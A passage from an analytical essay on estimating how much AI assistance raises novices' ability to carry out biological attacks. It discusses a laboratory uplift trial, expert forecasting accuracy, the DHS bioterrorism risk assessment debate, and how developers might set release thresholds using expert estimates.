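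These estimates are compatible with both no benefit and a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the original comparison had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in the internet group succeeded. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a twofold effect. The trial is still strong evidence against the 15-point increase implied by the median forecasts, since the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9.

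Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early advantage carries over to every later step. AI may have been most useful for getting started. That would matter more over a year than over eight weeks, because people who had started would have more time to finish.

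The data on growing cells come close to a measured curve of success over time. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45. By the end, 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group had succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This gives some support to Clymer and colleagues' treatment of AI help as time saved. But participants worked on several tasks at once, so the dates partly reflect which task they chose first. The other core tasks have no halfway date because fewer than half of either group completed them.

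Only the cell task had enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check whether AI helped some people more than others. They found no sign that its effect depended on reasoning ability or on experience with biology or AI. But with about 150 people, they could easily have missed a large difference. The results are compatible with AI multiplying the odds of success for people with more AI experience by anywhere from about a quarter as much as it did for others to slightly more than it did for others. People who used the AI models more heavily did not do detectably better.

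Reasoning ability did predict success at growing cells, with each additional standard deviation on a non-verbal test nearly doubling the odds. The participants who took the test scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population, and nearly nine in ten studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If the pattern holds outside the trial, about 40 percent of a more ordinary group without AI would have succeeded at this task, instead of 55 percent.

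### How the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues asked the same forecasters to estimate the chance that humans cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

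A small change is defensible because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of novices has little bearing on leaks from professional laboratories. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to carry out a full virus project by much more.

Their answers to hypothetical questions about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models also suggest that they attributed most of the risk to something other than novices. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. These points lie almost on a straight line, and extending it gives a risk of about 0.2 percent if no novice succeeded.

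The hypothetical answers do not fit well with the original forecasts. Before the result, the median forecasts were that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed and that the outbreak risk was 0.3 percent. But someone who expected 27 percent to succeed, and thought a 25 percent success rate would mean a risk of 0.7 percent, should have put the risk at 0.7 percent or more from the start. Medians of separate questions can be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent, but the mismatch suggests that many forecasters had not worked out what their views on novices implied for the risk.

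The second round of estimates spanned a notably narrower range than the first. Parry and colleagues think the forecasters agreed more because they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Since they saw both, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from each.

The forecasters may also have followed the 2025 result too closely. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent, and half of them gave a figure between 6 and 7.5 percent. The trial's data only narrow the 2025 rate to between 2 and 13 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. If better advice raises the success rate to 20 percent, forecasters will have greatly underestimated the uplift a year after greatly overestimating it.

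### Later models, longer efforts and other novices

AI developers release new models much faster than researchers can run new trials. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four new frontier models appeared while this trial was running. Setting it up took a team of four more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published yet.

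The trial also doesn't show how many participants would have succeeded with more time, because each had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. If the internet group had continued to succeed at the same average rate, about 36 percent would have completed the core tasks within a year. But the result is also consistent with only the five people who succeeded being able to do so, in which case the figure would have stayed near 7 percent.

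The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had put a science graduate's chance of technical success at 0.8 percent after three months. The trial's 6.6 percent after eight weeks is compatible with this, because Hong and colleagues simplified the DNA task and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. For both figures to be right, only about one in eight of the people who can complete the core tasks would manage the full project. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. METR considers the baseline one of the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed strongly about what novices can do unaided.

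Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 7.8 percent of the internet group and 6.3 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, so early departures do not explain the low success rate. Participants were not allowed to study outside their sessions, whereas a motivated novice could read every evening. But someone acting alone would have had to find materials and a laboratory. These two differences push the estimate in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown.

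Other trials of novices do not fill the gap. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a large benefit from AI on computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and another 47 with scientific backgrounds typically did one longer programming task each. On three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

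The published trials may not be typical of all the trials that researchers have run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. The interviewees discussed 16 trials, three of which they did not expect to publish because of security or commercial concerns. They also said that a fair comparison group is becoming harder to define, because ordinary software increasingly includes AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI during the sessions, but four people in the internet group still said they had occasionally used it to help with the study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

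### A test that AI passed years early

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the AI models themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, most experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of practical laboratory questions until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, months after the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

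The test measures the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Using a high-scoring AI model does not automatically give a person that ability. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts of the test they took, and novices using AI scored 28 percent. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone is due to the novices having used older models, from 2025.

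The two forecasting errors are therefore compatible. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to answer difficult laboratory questions, and they expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the first large trial. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also overestimated treatment effects, on average, in social science experiments, so the second error is not unique to biology.

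In a forecast of total risk, underestimating AI's progress can partly offset overestimating how often novices succeed with it. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives AI a 20 percent chance of passing the virology test by the summer. She expects 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if it passes and 12 percent if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 15 percent. AI then passes the test, and 5 percent of the novices succeed. Her overall forecast is three times the actual rate, but her estimate for the case in which AI passes is more than five times the actual rate. Underestimating AI matters less with each test it passes, and once that error no longer matters, nothing offsets the overestimate of novices' success.

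### Whether accuracy on one question carries over to another

Cooke's classical model assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Researchers can test part of this by setting aside some of the seed questions, weighting the experts by their performance on the rest, and scoring the weighted panel on the questions set aside. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies. When they used four-fifths of the seed questions to set the weights, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one on a combined score for calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies.

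The weighted panels did better overall because their ranges were much more informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off may suit a developer that wants to state a best estimate. A developer that wants to claim it is 95 percent sure the risk is below a threshold has more reason to prefer equal weights, because its claim depends on the ranges being wide enough.

Clemen had been more sceptical in his 2008 *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, arguing that performance weights had no clear advantage on questions left out of the weighting. He had left out one question at a time, which Cooke called unfair to the method because removing a question an expert answered badly gives her more weight on that same question. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke was defending his own method, and even in his preferred test the hidden questions come from the same set as the others. The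 test therefore can't show whether skill carries over to a question as different as how many novices would persist for a year.

Long-range forecasts of mass-casualty attacks are the closest thing to a track record for estimates of how long a novice's attempt takes and how often it succeeds, but they are hard to score. In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed more than 80 security specialists. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 percent and the chance of a major biological attack at about 33 percent, but neither happened.

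Ten years without either attack is only weak evidence that the specialists were alarmist. If the two risks were independent, their average answers implied a 48 percent chance that neither attack would happen, while estimates of 2 percent for each risk would have implied a 96 percent chance. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimates by a factor of only two. The survey also covered attacks by states and organised groups, so it provides little information about novices.

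The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction, on which their medians differed a hundredfold. It also suggests that superforecasters may not generally be more accurate than experts, although they were on the laboratory trial.

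To see whether accuracy was linked to views on risk, Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best forecast 12 results of the trial: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Before the result, this group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. The middle half of the group still ranged from 0.01 to about 0.7 percent, a factor of more than 70. People who agreed about what novices can do in a laboratory could therefore disagree widely about the risk.

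The group's lower median may not reflect better judgement either. All 12 results came from one trial in which novices did worse than most people expected. Anyone who tends to give low numbers would have scored well on several of them and probably given a low figure for the outbreak too. To separate skill from a habit of guessing low, researchers would need to score the same people on questions whose answers turned out to be surprisingly high, such as the date when AI would pass the virology test.

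## Whether the numbers can carry a decision

A developer that releases or withholds an AI system on the strength of expert estimates relies on four premises:

1. The experts know something relevant.
2. The developer can bound their errors or push them towards caution.
3. It makes sense to give probabilities for people who choose what to do and adapt to defences.
4. The decision stays the same across the range of estimates that remains.

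Weaknesses in the first three matter less if every defensible estimate leads to the same decision.

### Whether the experts know enough

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, doubt that experts can predict what attackers will do. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting as evidence that experts' probabilities for the actions of nations, combatants and leaders are slightly less useful than random guesses. They add that experts disagree with one another and that nobody can independently reproduce the experts' estimates.

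This objection applies more to some inputs than to others. The time-cost curve describes how people perform at a task, and in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the median forecast for novices without AI was compatible with the result. The forecast for novices with AI was far too high. Nobody has tested how well experts predict how long novices will keep trying, but giving up is a choice, so Tetlock's findings are a greater worry there. A developer therefore has some reason to trust a panel's estimates of success without AI, less reason to trust its estimates of AI's effect, and very little reason to trust its estimates of persistence.

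A developer that rejects all these estimates still has to decide whether to release the system, and either choice implies a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. The estimates only have to be better than the unstated guess the developer would otherwise rely on. Stating an estimate also lets other people see which part they dispute. Righetti points out that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. A reader can still compare their inputs one by one.

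Readers may trust a printed number more than the guess behind it deserves. Presenting the figures with a discussion of what they leave out may help. Righetti reports that many researchers want terrorism risk analyses to be "semi-quantitative", including qualitative considerations, because attacks are relatively rare.

### Whether errors can be pushed towards caution

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires experts to choose conservative inputs. It can be unclear which direction is conservative, even for the baseline, which is the novice's chance of success without AI. If experts put the chance with AI at 2 percent, lowering the baseline from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the uplift from 1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the lower baseline is conservative. But if they instead estimate that AI doubles the novice's chance, the same change cuts the uplift from 1 to 0.1 points.

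Even when the cautious direction is clear, choosing a cautious value for every input can go too far, because the inputs are multiplied together. Suppose the expected number of deaths per year is the product of three independent factors: the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the deaths from a success. Each has a log-normal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. If the product of the three medians is 10 deaths a year, the product of the three 95th percentiles is 10,000.

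Three independent factors are rarely all that high at once, so the true 95th percentile is much lower. Each factor's 95th percentile is one order of magnitude above its median. The squares of independent spreads add, so the product's 95th percentile is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or 1.73, orders of magnitude above its median, which is a factor of about 54.

The overall mean is also about 19 times the overall median. Each of the three factors has a spread σ of ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, so its mean is exp(σ²/2), or about 2.66, times its median. The means of independent factors multiply, which gives 2.66³, or about 19.

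| Figure used | Deaths a year | Chance that the true toll is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Medians multiplied | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 190 | 11% |
| True 95th percentile | 540 | 5% |
| 95th percentiles multiplied | 10,000 | 0.2% |

If the threshold is 1,000 expected deaths a year, a developer that multiplied the 95th percentiles would withhold a system whose expected toll is 190. If the threshold is 100, a developer that multiplied the medians would release the same system, although its expected toll is nearly twice the limit. The first error is the "crying wolf" that Clymer and colleagues warn about. It delays the release needlessly, and staff and regulators who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a justified one.

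Simulation avoids both errors. The analyst draws a value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the three, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The analyst can then read the mean and any percentile directly from the results.

#### When cautious inputs are not cautious enough

The figure of 54 assumes that the factors are independent. But an expert who underestimates novices' skill may also underestimate how many of them will try, since people attempt what they think they can do. If the logarithms of each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile would be about 280 times the median and the mean about 360 times. The mean would exceed the 95th percentile because a few extreme cases contribute most of it. Some of those cases may be impossible, since no chance of success can exceed 100 percent, but positive correlation would still raise the figure above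 54.

Whether multiplying cautious inputs overshoots also depends on calibration. If the experts are overconfident, the truth might exceed their stated 95th percentiles one time in five instead of one time in twenty. Even with independent factors, the true 95th percentile of the product would then be about 2,400 times the median, so the supposedly extreme figure of 1,000 would be too low. Software developers' ranges are often at least this much too narrow, so a developer can't assume that multiplying cautious inputs always gives too high a figure.

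Two large errors might therefore cancel out, but nobody could tell from the final figure whether they had. It seems better to ask experts for their honest distributions, widen them if the experts have been overconfident on questions with known answers, and model any dependence between factors. The developer can then apply caution once, by choosing which percentile of the result must fall below the threshold.

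### Whether probabilities suit people who adapt

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may look for the weakest building. Analysts in the United States argued for years about whether this makes expert probabilities unsuitable for assessing terrorism risk.

The argument began with a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. The assessment used an event tree, a method from nuclear safety that starts with one event and branches at each later step. In a reactor, the first branch might be whether a pump fails. Some branches in the DHS tree were decisions, such as which target an attacker would choose, and experts gave a probability for each. DHS ranked the agents by the results and intended the ranking to guide biodefence spending.

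DHS asked for an outside review, which the National Research Council published as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its central objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". On this view, experts should describe what attackers want, know and can afford, and a model should then calculate which option serves the attackers best, given the defences they can see. The Council also found mathematical errors and advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults.

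The review considered probability theory well suited to the task. It accepted that experts could assess attackers' decisions if they took all the relevant conditions into account, though it called this daunting. One of its criticisms was that DHS had asked experts for a whole distribution over each probability when the expected values alone would have produced the same analysis. Expected values are enough to calculate expected harm, as in the three-factor example, but a claim to be 95 percent sure about the risk needs the distributions.

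Five members of the review committee restated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to that choice of target and that choice of weapon, multiplied them, and found the risk insignificant. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because any one detailed plot is improbable in advance, and an event tree finds the total risk by adding up many of them. The stronger objection is that attackers look for the plots with the worst consequences, so if experts judge attackers' choices separately from the consequences, the tree will give those plots too little weight.

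#### The defence

DHS commissioned a reply from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts. They agreed that the probability of an attack is by far the hardest input to assess, but argued that experts can assess it for a stated set of defences and a stated view of attackers' aims, then reassess it when either changes. They also thought ranking attacks by likelihood was easier than giving absolute probabilities. Five of seven prominent risk and decision analysts polled for DHS agreed that event trees and similar methods are useful for terrorism. The other two wanted to add other methods, and none of the seven wanted to replace probabilities altogether.

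The poll supports the general approach, not the 2006 assessment, which the seven did not necessarily know. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) later developed the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, writing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural or engineered hazards in this respect.

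#### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 article against that claim. Brown had sat on the review committee, so neither side was neutral. In one of their examples, an attacker chooses between two ports. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at port A and a 60 percent chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both.

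If the attacker knows no more than the defender, he attacks B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that he learns it would fail and attacks A instead, which the defender has left exposed. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.

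| What the attacker can find out | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's experts could be perfectly calibrated in every row and still recommend the wrong defence, because they don't know which row they are in. Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is to protect both ports lightly. An analyst who disagrees could reply that the defender should assign each row a probability and average across them. If the rows are equally likely, that also favours protecting both ports, with 136,000 expected deaths against 194,000. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to models that ignore what attackers can learn than to the use of probabilities. Brown and Cox partly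 concede this when they write that using expert judgement is not itself the problem.

Their example about past success rates bears more directly on novices. The figures are invented.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

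Each kind of attacker does about twice as well with method B. Method A looks four times as dangerous in the last row only because trained attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row would defend against method A. If the new defences push everyone towards method B, the success rate roughly doubles for both groups. Real records often omit the attacker's training, so an analyst may have only the last row.

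#### Novices as adapting attackers

In the uplift model, the objection mainly affects the number of attempts and the effort distribution, which both depend on people's choices. The chance of success after a fixed time on a fixed route is mostly a technical matter, but the novice also chooses the route. The example safety case includes the claim that the AI assistant can raise risk above the threshold through only one route, and the evidence is again "expert assessment". If the developer guards that route well, a novice may ask for help with a different one.

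Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the safeguards on a harmful task that is unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work. If people can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with others of the same type. Experts would have to recognise the easiest route but, as with the choice to protect both ports, they wouldn't have to predict which route novices will take.

An attacker's choice of when to act also affects his chance of success. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when his chance of success that day reaches a level he has set. Someone who waits for a 90 percent chance will succeed more often, but act later, than someone who settles for 30 percent. A "chance of success given an attempt" is therefore undefined until the expert knows how patient the attackers are, which is another reason to ask one panel about success and persistence together.

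Publishing an estimate can also change the behaviour it describes. In Brown and Cox's simplest case, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the third, reasoning that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would fail. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. Novices might likewise start sooner if a developer announced that its safeguards delayed them by only a week, or not start at all if it announced a year. A novice is less able than an organised group to research several methods, though an AI assistant could do some of that research for him.

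The defence by Ezell and colleagues holds up if developers treat each probability as conditional on a named route, a stated set of safeguards and what novices can be expected to know. The estimate is no longer valid when any of these changes. A developer that improves its filters but keeps last year's estimate of who will try, and by which route, makes the mistake the National Research Council warned about.

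### Whether the decision survives the remaining range

Righetti's estimates can settle one decision but leave another open. He estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from lone-actor epidemics from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the threshold he gives for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. His reviewers' medians rose from 2,000 to 8,000, an increase worth $50 billion at the same value per death, or half the threshold.

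But the reviewers' ranges were very wide, from 100 to 68,000 deaths without the coaching and from 550 to 250,000 with it. Log-normal curves with the same medians and equally wide ranges have means of about 14,000 and 45,000. The increase in the mean is about 31,000 deaths, or $260 billion, well above the threshold. The same estimates therefore fall below the threshold if the analyst uses medians and above it if the analyst uses means. Means are the right choice for expected harm, but here they depend on the tails of curves that the reviewers did not supply.

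Deciding whether to pay for a safeguard is easier. Even the reviewers' 5th percentile estimates rise by 450 deaths a year with AI, a loss valued at nearly $4 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented most of the increase would be worth buying at the low, middle and high estimates. This comparison assumes that if the low estimate without AI is right, so is the low estimate with AI, which is plausible because uncertainty about how many people would try affects both.

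#### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis finds out which inputs could change a decision. The simplest kind moves one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. Suppose a developer won't release a system that adds more than 100 expected deaths a year, and its experts give these invented figures:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting deaths a year |
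|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 3 | 10 | 30 | 4.5 to 45 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.45% | 5 to 45 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 to 150 |

The central figures give an estimate of 15 deaths. The number of deaths per success is the only input that can raise the estimate above 100 by itself, but the number of attempts and the added chance of success raise it to 135 when both are high. Varying the inputs one at a time misses such combinations, and the developer might wrongly conclude that those two inputs don't matter. The analyst should therefore also vary the inputs together, as a simulation does.

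Anyone who doubts an input should be able to try another value. The National Research Council complained that the DHS software was slow and needed its creators to run it, and recommended a tool that could quickly test new assumptions. Righetti, and separately Clymer and colleagues, have published interactive versions of their models.

#### What to measure next

An input that strongly affects an estimate isn't always worth measuring. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even when it makes predictions more accurate.

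Suppose that withholding an AI system does the public as much harm as 20 deaths a year, because people lose its benefits. The developer doesn't know whether there will be 6 or 14 attempts a year, or whether release will add 0.5 expected deaths per attempt because novices soon give up, or 4 because many persist. All four combinations are equally likely, so the averages are 10 attempts and 2.25 deaths per attempt, and the expected toll from release is 22.5 deaths a year. The developer withholds the system because 22.5 is more than 20.

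If the developer could learn the number of attempts before deciding, it would release the system at 6 attempts, with 13.5 expected deaths, and withhold it at 14. The average loss would fall from 20 to 16.75. If it could instead learn how long novices persist, it would release the system if they soon give up, with 5 expected deaths, and withhold it otherwise. The average loss would fall to 12.5, more than twice the reduction from learning the number of attempts. Once the developer knows how long novices persist, also learning the number of attempts would not reduce the loss further, because neither 6 nor 14 would change its decision.

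With real estimates, the most valuable measurement depends on how the developer has written its threshold. If the threshold is an absolute number of deaths, the number of people who try and the harm from a success may matter most, and trials can measure neither. Knowing exactly how many people have the necessary skill would probably have made Righetti's reviewers only slightly less uncertain about expected deaths. If the threshold is a ratio to the risk without AI, the number of people who try and the harm from a success cancel out as long as AI changes neither. The decision then depends on the two success curves and on persistence.

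Laboratory trials already provide some evidence about success, but persistence has had less attention. A rough proxy for it would be fairly cheap to measure. Researchers could give volunteers a difficult, harmless project to do alone at home, with no timetable or hourly pay, and record when each one stops. The volunteers would lack an attacker's motives, so their times would be a poor guide to how long an attacker would persist. But if half of them had an AI assistant, the trial could show whether the assistant keeps people going, and in earlier examples the answer changed the uplift severalfold.

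### What rules require and developers publish

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring this kind of reasoning, though it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties cover systemic risks, which include lowering the barriers to chemical or biological weapons, according to a Commission statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

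CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers that sign the code must model how harmful scenarios might unfold and estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They then compare the estimates with measurable risk tiers they set in advance, and decide whether to proceed. The law firm BCLP adds in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, and repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months.

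A tier can be measurable without using the quantities in the uplift model. For example, a developer could easily check whether an AI "scores higher than specialists on a virology test" without asking how long novices persist. The yearly review is also slow for estimates that depend on current safeguards and AI, since several new models may appear within a year.

Developers' public statements have mostly concerned capabilities. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its high-risk threshold. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, and later activated them. Clymer and colleagues quote both statements as evidence that release decisions may soon depend heavily on safeguards. Neither statement includes an estimate of a novice's chance of success or how long an attempt would take.

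As of October 2026, no developer seems to have published expert estimates of how long novices would keep trying or how their chance of success grows with time. The published figures come from outside researchers such as Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the developer in the example safety case is hypothetical. Developers may have such estimates in internal files or in their reports to the AI Office, but outsiders can't check them there.

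In its assessment, DHS scaled the results to show the agents' relative risk and did not specify the scaling factor. The National Research Council found that this made the results impossible to understand or reproduce. It said decision-makers need some sense of how large the risk is, though it didn't ask for precise probabilities. A developer that reports only that a model is "below our threshold" gives readers even less information, because they can't tell how close the estimate came to the threshold or whether a different panel would have put it above.
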